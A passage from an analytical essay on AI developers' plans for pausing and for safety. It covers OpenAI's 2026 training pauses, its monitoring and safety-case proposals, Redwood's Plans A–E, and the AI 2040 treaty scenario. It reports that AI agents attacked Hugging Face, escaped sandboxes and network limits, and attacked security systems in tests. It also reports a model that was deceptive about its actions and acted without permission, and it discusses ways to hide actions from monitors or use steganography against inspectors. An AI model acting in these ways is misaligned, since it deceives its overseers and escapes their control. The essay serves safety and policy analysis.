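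He is right that a complete solution is too much to ask for now. A developer can still say what conditions it would require before building a system it couldn't oversee, and what it would do if those conditions weren't met. If amplified oversight stopped working, for example, DeepMind's second line of defence might contain its existing models, but it couldn't supply the trusted AI researchers that bootstrapping needs. DeepMind would then have to stop adding capability or rely on research it couldn't verify, and how long it could stop would depend on the length of its lead.

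## OpenAI's stated goals and its training pauses of 2026

OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, has published a plan for what it would do if a rival were close to overtaking it. In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

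This plan applies only when another developer is about to get there first, and doesn't cover how OpenAI would use a lead of its own. It could still gain time for the project in front. If OpenAI were three months behind a careful leader and the next rival were eight months behind that leader, OpenAI's withdrawal would lengthen the lead from three months to eight. The leader could also use OpenAI's staff and compute. Karnofsky hoped for something similar when he suggested that Magma might merge with its competitors.

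The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help and how likely that rival is to succeed. OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to decide that no rival is careful enough.

OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it listed the clause among the parts of its structure that align its incentives with a good outcome. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the clause (Euronews, 2026), but the Charter was still on its website that June with the clause in it, so it is unclear whether the promise holds. Earlier in April, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. That view is hard to reconcile with putting OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project.

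### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work, as Bowman proposed a year later. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

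The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. If the company's compute grew tenfold over the four years, the pledged compute would be 2% of the total by the end.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share of compute.

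### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI still wants AI to do alignment research, now as part of a broader goal of automating AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, the company has met its target of building an automated research intern by September. This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

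By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much the agents run, which is a poor guide to how much they contribute. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

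OpenAI gives automated safety research as one of its reasons for pursuing the target, but doesn't say what share of the AI labour would go to that research. It also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume safety work will keep pace. In a separate September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

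*Research acceleration* commits OpenAI to slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. If the safety work is late, OpenAI will have to miss its March 2028 target or break that commitment.

### When OpenAI's own rules require it to stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets one condition under which OpenAI might delay training. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a system with High capability. A system with Critical capability also needs them during development, so a training run may have to wait.

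A Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall level of risk doesn't increase. This gives OpenAI a reason to relax its requirements when a rival is careless, whereas the Charter would have had it stop racing a careful rival that was ahead.

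### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI first stopped a large amount of training in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs the software environments its models train in, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the two-week pause public on 18 August.

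OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. It had previously concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A real breach could therefore continue for about an hour after detection.

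The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. This safety tax remains after the pause ends. If all of a developer's research consisted of monitored model activity and its compute stayed fixed, work that used to take five weeks would take six.

OpenAI reviewed each kind of paused work separately and let it resume once it met the new controls, so there was no single restart date. Safety and alignment work got priority.

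The second delay began after a test gave preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI announced this evidence on 7 August. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI moved it into higher-security environments, and much of the research on it had to wait until those were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

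OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Meanwhile, it used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI does not say when the large run's delay began. If it began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks.

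Some of the safety results from this period look good. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's improvement, so the pause explains at most part of it. The tests also imitated an incident that OpenAI had already studied, which makes them weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

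### Where the compute went

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra slowed work on that model much more than they slowed the company's research as a whole. In the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs, and that total use fell by about 2%.

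OpenAI concludes that when a developer restricts one use of compute, the compute will naturally move to other uses. A company could therefore announce a pause on its best model and use nearly all its chips for capability work on its next-best model. It would lose some time on the best model, because researchers couldn't test their ideas at full scale, but it would gain little safety research from the freed chips. To use a lead as *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends, the company also has to decide where those chips go.

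The July shutdown was broader and did sharply reduce total training compute. Until 6 August, most of the GPUs running Astra-class reinforcement learning were used to test safety and security improvements.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's new network restrictions through a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

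OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding what they were doing.

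The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. Its frontier training environments no longer have live internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command.

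OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that neither organisation had verified the repairs.

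### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because the new model had behaved worse in alignment tests. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the model's problems. Astra 6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. So the good behaviour OpenAI had measured in Astra a few weeks earlier did not carry over reliably to the next version.

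OpenAI set no date or restart condition for GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and build later GPT-6 models from it. The company therefore gave up the income and publicity of one release but kept most of the technical progress. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

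Mowshowitz welcomed the decision and proposed that Anthropic respond in kind. He thought Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic a clear lead, and that the company could wait until the end of the year to release a stronger model unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or another developer caught up.

If Mowshowitz was right about that edge, OpenAI was behind Anthropic, its main rival, when it paused in September, so it had no lead to use up in the sense Carlsmith describes. The pause would then be stronger evidence of willingness to stop than a pause by a developer with a comfortable lead, although the incident had also put OpenAI under heavy public pressure.

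### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that week, on 28 September, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants, and new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

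The developer would have to argue that three kinds of protection are adequate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them:

- **Alignment training.** The developer checks its training tasks and scoring so that it doesn't reward cheating. It also tracks whether models recognise that they are being tested, and sets levels at which this would block the run. Automated graders don't see a model's written reasoning, so that it stays useful for monitoring.
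- **Containment.** The developer repeatedly attacks its own sandboxes and research systems with partly trained versions of the frontier model, after analysing whether it is safe to do so.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. The developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

Several senior executives would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The veto would give OpenAI's head of safety a power that Shah's team at Google DeepMind lacks. The research executives responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews.

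The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a company's use of the finished model for its own research. Bowman's second chapter and OpenAI's 2028 target both depend on that use. OpenAI has some separate protection, since Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before broad internal use. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described safety cases as part of its own process. ITHome reports that the company expects such measures to slow its releases.

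Outside evaluators may make the arguments easier to trust. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges, but has not yet proved in court, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company put growth ahead of safety.

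### How much lead OpenAI would give up

OpenAI's documents on its goals, risk framework and pauses don't specify how many months of lead it would give up, what minimum lead it would keep or how far it would let a rival pull ahead. In a September policy post, OpenAI wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace of AI progress", and that it would slow or stop when going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. Unlike Anthropic's promise to delay, OpenAI's doesn't lapse when the lead disappears, though OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

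OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause add up to 25 days. If all of its capability work had stopped for that long, a rival three months behind would have closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The actual loss of lead could be smaller, because some work continued, or larger, because the biggest run waited longer than two weeks.

These pauses lasted about as long as it took to repair security systems and run a round of tests, which is far too short for the alignment research that Greenblatt wants years for. They show that OpenAI will stop for a few weeks after a visible failure. It is still untested whether OpenAI would stop for six months because an argument for safety was weak, without any incident.

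OpenAI has since asked for rules that would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but didn't say how large it was. They proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. They also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

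Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which might be able to set such thresholds.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure even though this information is commercially sensitive. For their figures to be comparable, companies would need to use the same test text and correct for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

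Perplexity mostly reflects what a model learns from text before reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's pauses concerned what its models did during or after reinforcement learning. Two models built from the same base, such as GPT-6.1 Astra and the successor OpenAI hopes to make from it, could start with the same perplexity but differ greatly in how often they exceed their authority. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what their models do.

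## Redwood Research's Plans A to E, sorted by political will

The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would work only if rival developers and governments accepted them too. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research describes five strategies for preventing an AI takeover, ordered by the political will each one needs, and so by how much cooperation of this kind a careful developer can expect. More political will generally means more time for safety work.

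| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time gained | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About ten years | Extensive safety work while AI capability rises slowly |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leaders of the leading AI company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick handoff |
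| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of AI systems and preparing a handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Raising political will |

No developer needs a lead under Plan A, because the agreement slows everyone. Plan B needs only one government. The United States could slow all its own companies together, so only their lead over the nearest foreign developer would matter. Amodei estimates that this lead is at most a year, so the government would probably have to lengthen it as well.

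Plan C is close to Karnofsky's scenario. Greenblatt expects its handoff to be fast and possibly "janky", or makeshift.

Under Plan D, the company won't give up its lead, but a small team, perhaps ten people in each company, works on safety with limited compute and tries to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. This was roughly the situation in 2025. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what such a team could have done without its managers, but they lasted weeks, short of the two months at which Plan C begins. Under Plan E, there is hardly anyone to do the safety work, so Greenblatt puts the effort into raising political will.

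If AI does much of the research, the differences in time between the plans are effectively larger. At ten times the normal speed, Plan A would allow the equivalent of about 100 years of safety research, Plan B 10 to 30 years, and Plan C 20 months to 7.5 years. All three would allow far less if AI sped up only part of the work.

### What the risk estimates imply

Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and he has since raised his Plan A estimate to about 19%. He thinks a risk as low as 7% would require a nearly ideal version of the plan. Using the newer estimate, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by about 58%, down from 84% with the original one.

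The overall risk R also depends on how likely each plan is. If p is the chance that the world follows a plan and r is the takeover risk under it, then

R = p(A)·r(A) + p(B)·r(B) + p(C)·r(C) + p(D)·r(D) + p(E)·r(E).

If companies become somewhat more willing to delay, and ten percentage points of probability move from Plan D to Plan C, the overall risk R falls by 0.10 × (0.45 − r(C)). With a risk of 25% under Plan C, a number chosen only for illustration, the reduction is two percentage points. It could exceed 3.8 points only if the risk under Plan C were lower than Greenblatt's original estimate for Plan A.

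Moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers the overall risk by three points, while moving ten points from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by 2.6 points on the revised estimate. By these figures, raising the chance that a company has a small safety team instead of none reduces risk slightly more than raising the chance of an international agreement by the same amount, and it is probably much easier.

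### Why Greenblatt favours work on Plans C and D

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The value of preparing for a plan depends on both how likely the plan is and how much the preparation would help. Suppose some research lowers the takeover risk by five percentage points under one plan and does nothing under the others. It would lower the overall risk by two points if that plan had a 40% chance of happening, but by only a quarter of a point if the chance were 5%.

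Additional safety research has less to gain under Plan A, because the plan needs an agreement that may never come and its risk is already fairly low. Plan E has the most risk, but almost nobody is in a position to reduce it. Plans C and D leave a substantial risk that people inside the companies could reduce, so Greenblatt thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role. Employees would make up the small team in Plan D, and a company's leaders decide whether to use its lead as Plan C requires.

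Work on Plan D is also useful if things go better than expected. A safety method that ten people can apply with little compute still works if their managers later agree to a delay, but a team that can't stop capability work can't use a procedure that requires stopping it for six months.

This reasoning supports preparing for the likelier plans, but it is less useful for deciding whether to try to change which plan is likely. People can also raise political will. By July 2026, about 40 members of the US Congress, roughly 7%, had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. If campaigning can move ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A as easily as from Plan D to Plan C, Plan A's international agreement may be the better target. Greenblatt's figures can't settle that because they don't measure how hard each shift would be.

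### AI 2040: a treaty in place of a lead

In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which develops the most ambitious of the five plans into a year-by-year scenario. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt as one of six authors, with Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Greenblatt can hold without contradiction that Plan A would be the best outcome and that most people should prepare for a worse one. AI Futures Project calls the scenario "the least bad plan we currently know of".

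The scenario turns on a deal between the United States and China. By the late 2020s both governments fear that AI is slipping out of their control, but neither will slow down alone. As they don't trust each other, each has to be safe under the deal even if the other tries to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some writing to the scenario, explains how they would do this:

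1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all in places over which one government or the other has strong influence.
2. They track down existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records can lead inspectors to the rest. The scenario's authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of them.
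3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The equipment that would let them see what the chips are doing needs another year or two of development.

AI development stops for a while at the start of the deal. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek then resume training models, but under a capability limit that both countries raise together. People everywhere can use the resulting systems. Other countries agree to the same rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

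### Why no developer keeps its lead

The deal removes most of what gives a developer a lead. Under total research transparency, developers let each other and the public see their AI research, and keep only their model weights private. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the two countries decide what to regulate. Each can see the other's research, object to a particular line of work, and negotiate a ban on it.

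A developer that finds a better training method therefore can't stay ahead for long by keeping it secret. A developer with more chips also gains little, because it can't train past the shared limit. The deal provides the time for safety work, and a careful company doesn't fall behind by using that time.

A large lead might also let a company, or the government that controls it, seize power, which is a reason to avoid one. *AI 2027* ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox, the new scenario's principles include keeping several companies at a similar level, with none overwhelmingly ahead. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that the proposal would spread power across more companies and countries.

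The only lead left is the one that the countries in the deal must keep over anyone building AI in secret, and each year they delay uses up some of it. In effect, these countries are in the position of Magma, Karnofsky's careful company, and the secret project is their rival.

### Chips, algorithms and reversibility

The plan is meant to slow AI down, with what progress remains coming mainly from more computing power and as little as possible from better algorithms. This is because chips are much easier to count and destroy than algorithms, which can't be taken away from a side that already knows them. If one side breaks the deal, the other can destroy its data centres, a threat described in the plan as "mutually assured compute destruction".

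To make the threat credible, some American chips would go to places within easy reach of China, such as Mongolia. When a reader objected that Mongolia doesn't have enough electricity, a co-author replied that data centres this large would need new power stations anywhere.

Open research serves the same purpose. A company has less reason to fund the development of a new algorithm if its competitors can use it immediately, so publication should discourage algorithmic progress, the kind that would be hardest to undo. AI Futures Project accepts that some algorithmic progress will happen anyway and that solving alignment probably requires some.

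Reversibility matters because the countries would make these decisions with limited knowledge. If a new system turns out to be dangerous, they can shut it down, and if the deal fails, they can still destroy the chips. The handoff comes last because it is the step people might be unable to reverse.

### What happens in the extra decade

In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capability, leaving it at the level of the best human experts. They don't assume that systems this capable are aligned, and they rely mainly on control for safety, much like Google DeepMind's second line of defence. The data centres have such slow connections to the outside that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do. Teams test the defences with models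 that act as if they were misaligned.

The deal also makes it easier to keep one of these safeguards, monitoring what a model writes before it acts. Developers in a race may adopt reasoning that people can't read if it makes a model more capable. The deal gives them less reason to do so.

These systems' first research task is to make themselves trustworthy enough for further alignment work. After that, Astral Codex Ten expects them to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In the best case, they replace current AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment people can prove. This would largely remove the need for the repeated audits in *Putting up Bumpers*.

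The scenario is a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Governments pay a dividend that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Most of this growth happens in special economic zones that all sides monitor, because rapid growth in only one country could start another arms race.

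Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Elected or ruling politicians still set ordinary policy. In the scenario, the AI starts to build superintelligence soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this is partly for the sake of the story. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100, people should let them wait.

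### Why the plan does not wait longer

A decade is much longer than the two to nine months of Plan C, but some critics would prefer to wait even longer. AI 2040 includes a "Plan S", a shutdown of AI development that might last more than 25 years. AI Futures Project considers this a serious option that may even be better than Plan A, but worries mainly that the deal would collapse before people had made good use of it.

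Arms control agreements often end early. Russia and the United States kept their limits on nuclear weapons for decades, but the last treaty broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that *AI 2040* gives about a 48% chance that its AI deal would collapse or be in serious trouble within ten years.

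If that danger were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year. The deal would then have a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good order, a 27% chance of lasting twenty, and about a 4% chance of lasting fifty. A constant danger is a simplification, since a deal may become more stable or more fragile with time, but these figures show why the plan calls for the expert-level systems to work on alignment early.

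Advances in technology are another reason to hurry. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could no longer find every computer capable of training one. While the world waits, it also faces other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, some of which AI might help prevent.

### The authors' own odds

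Friedman reports that the authors individually give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the plan happens, close to Greenblatt's revised figure of 19%.

If the two countries have a 10% chance of reaching the deal, and the deal then has a 52% chance of working properly for ten years, the chance of getting everything the scenario requires from it is only about 5%. That figure understates the deal's value, because a deal that failed in its seventh year would still have gained them seven years.

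Friedman thinks these admissions make the document more honest but expose its central problem. It is meant to stress-test a policy, yet it assumes the political change that the policy depends on. Even if inspectors could count chips, two governments would still have to agree to let them.

The objection is strong. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the planned hotline with China falls far short of joint control of the chip supply. The scenario needs an agreement by about 2029. Defenders of Plan A answer that governments may urgently want a plan after a crisis, and will choose from those that already exist. Astral Codex Ten adds that people who reject Plan A should say what they would have a government do instead. These arguments justify writing the plan down, but they give little reason to expect it to happen.

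### Would China's leaders agree and keep to the deal?

According to Astral Codex Ten, China might sign because its government shares some American fears about AI and because the country is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

One reader objected that this confuses China's interests with those of its leaders. A deal that made ordinary citizens very rich might weaken the leaders' hold over them, and the scenario models American politicians and executives in far more detail than their Chinese counterparts. Another reader replied that losing the race would be worse for China's leaders, since an America with superintelligence could remove them from power. This reply works only if the leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that they are losing. The second reader conceded that the leaders seemed to treat AI mainly as an important economic and military technology.

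China might also sign the deal and cheat. AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning in this scenario and concludes that it wouldn't be worth starting. A commenter disagreed because the deal would slow America down whether or not the covert project succeeded. It would, but that slowdown makes China more likely to sign, which the plan needs. The covert project would benefit China further only if it stayed hidden and progressed quickly, and if inspectors found it, China would risk losing the deal that had slowed its rival.

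*What Plan A Cannot Verify* considers the plan the best published blueprint, but argues that its weakest point is people's conduct rather than the technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can check what the people on each side intend to do.

### Could a secret project catch up?

One reader couldn't see why a covert project would take more than ten years to do what open competition would have done in about one. An author replied that the covert project would have far less compute. In the scenario, it has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. The world as a whole has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of it used for AI research.

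The hidden project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the world's research compute. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to match one year of the world's research. Extra compute probably brings diminishing returns, which helps the smaller project. If progress grew with the square root of compute, the project would need about 14 years, which is close to the published estimate. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since with a cube root it would take about six years, well within the life of the deal.

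Open research would also help the covert project, which could read everything that other developers published. This is another reason the authors prefer progress through compute, which a covert project can't copy from a paper. They also expect better lie detectors and inspection methods to rule out any covert project of that size by 2040.

A project with few chips could still win by finding a completely different kind of AI, perhaps one closer to the human brain. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than leading systems use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason for them to become more common. This is reasonable, but it relies on past experience, and a decade of work by expert-level AI would have no precedent.

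Inspectors might also miss forbidden research inside the licensed data centres. The authors concede that someone could use steganography, which means hiding one message inside another, to do research through the channels that inspectors monitor. Another reader pointed out that the plan has a numerical target for checking chips (99.99% confidence in having verified 99.9% of the compute) but none for steganography. A limit on how much information the monitored channels could hide would make the two halves of the inspection easier to compare.

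### Should research be open at all?

Several readers thought this was backwards. They argued that if someone discovers an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, publishing it would put it beyond anyone's control. One of them wanted governments to restrict AI research as they restrict work on nuclear weapons, with security clearances and criminal penalties. He argued that most progress has come from researchers sharing their ideas, so stopping that would slow the field more than anything in Plan A.

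Secrecy alone would not protect the deal. Another commenter noted that if American and Chinese experts worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would still learn of the algorithm, and each could then secretly run superintelligent systems. AI Futures Project also worries that limits on what researchers can say would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks and check a developer's safety case, but the group is open to tighter rules if the political will exists.

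Critics' better argument is that publication is irreversible. A government can make open research secret later, but it can't recall what people have already read. New methods might also make models that are already freely available much more dangerous. Publishing therefore fits badly with a plan that otherwise tries to keep every step reversible.

### Regulating algorithms or dismantling the chip industry

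The plan also requires regulators to notice and stop dangerous algorithmic work. One critic imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, but companies elsewhere copy the method before the American regulator has raised the matter with India. Months later there are signs that the method makes models more likely to scheme, and a president with many other problems has to persuade every government to reverse its adoption. The critic doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half, and expected companies that bent the rules to gain an advantage.

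He would rather dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, and would then only have to watch for new factories. He guessed that if the deal failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading systems again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time for another deal.

An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more if few other chips existed. A secret project could keep improving its algorithms for years while negotiations dragged on, and then automate its research. The critic thought that spies would probably discover such a project, and that governments worried enough to destroy their own factories would be unlikely to start one.

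The choice between Plan A and dismantling the industry depends on whether a long pause is useful in itself. Under Plan A, expert-level AI works on alignment throughout the pause, but if the deal collapses, the world is left with enormous numbers of chips and systems close to superintelligence. Dismantling the industry makes a collapse much less dangerous but gives up most of that research. If it is correct to estimate that the Plan A deal has about a 48% chance of serious trouble within ten years, Plan A needs a strong case that the research is worth the danger.

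### Can people control expert-level AI for years?

One commenter doubted that people would still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of AI systems as capable as humans. A defender of the plan answered that people staying in charge depends on whether controls can contain systems up to the level of top experts and whether those systems can solve alignment within a couple of years. The pause has to last longer if alignment takes more time, and the countries have to stop at a lower capability level if the controls fail at expert level.

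Unlike a company with a lead of a few months, the countries would have time to do this. But stopping at a lower capability level would leave them with weaker AI researchers, who would need more time, and the danger of collapse would continue throughout. The countries would also have to discover that their controls were inadequate before a model got past them, and OpenAI's September 2026 incident suggests that they might find out from an escape instead.

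### What is left if the deal collapses

A pause at today's level would let developers in other countries catch up with the leaders, even if none of them went further. With open research, nobody could then build a new lead. One reader therefore feared that if the pause collapsed, a race between two or three American companies would become one between dozens of developers around the world.

The plan's main safeguard against this is the countries' threat to destroy each other's data centres, which is also the part of the plan most likely to cause a war. If they carried out the threat, everyone would have to slow down again. If they didn't, the most careful developer would have better safety methods than before the deal, but it would start level with its rivals and so have no lead to use for Plan C.

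## The AI 2040 roadmap for a company one to twelve months ahead

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published this alignment roadmap in 2026 as a supplement to the scenario. It advises a company that has to rely on its own lead, in case governments never agree to a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. The roadmap develops Plan C, the third of Greenblatt's five tiers of political will, and covers when the company should pause and when it should hand off to AI. They call it a very rough draft and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes.

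Greenblatt and Larsen think that arguably the most likely outcome is that misaligned AI takes over even if the company follows their advice. A lead of a few months allows only a limited amount of safety work, so the company will sometimes have to go ahead at substantial risk because its rivals would create even more. It may never find out how large the risk was. They also expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan describes.

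That is gloomier than Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of about a 45% risk of takeover under Plan D, where the company gives up little or no lead. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, since the most likely of several outcomes can have a probability below half. But they are hard to combine into a single figure for Plan C.

### What the company starts with

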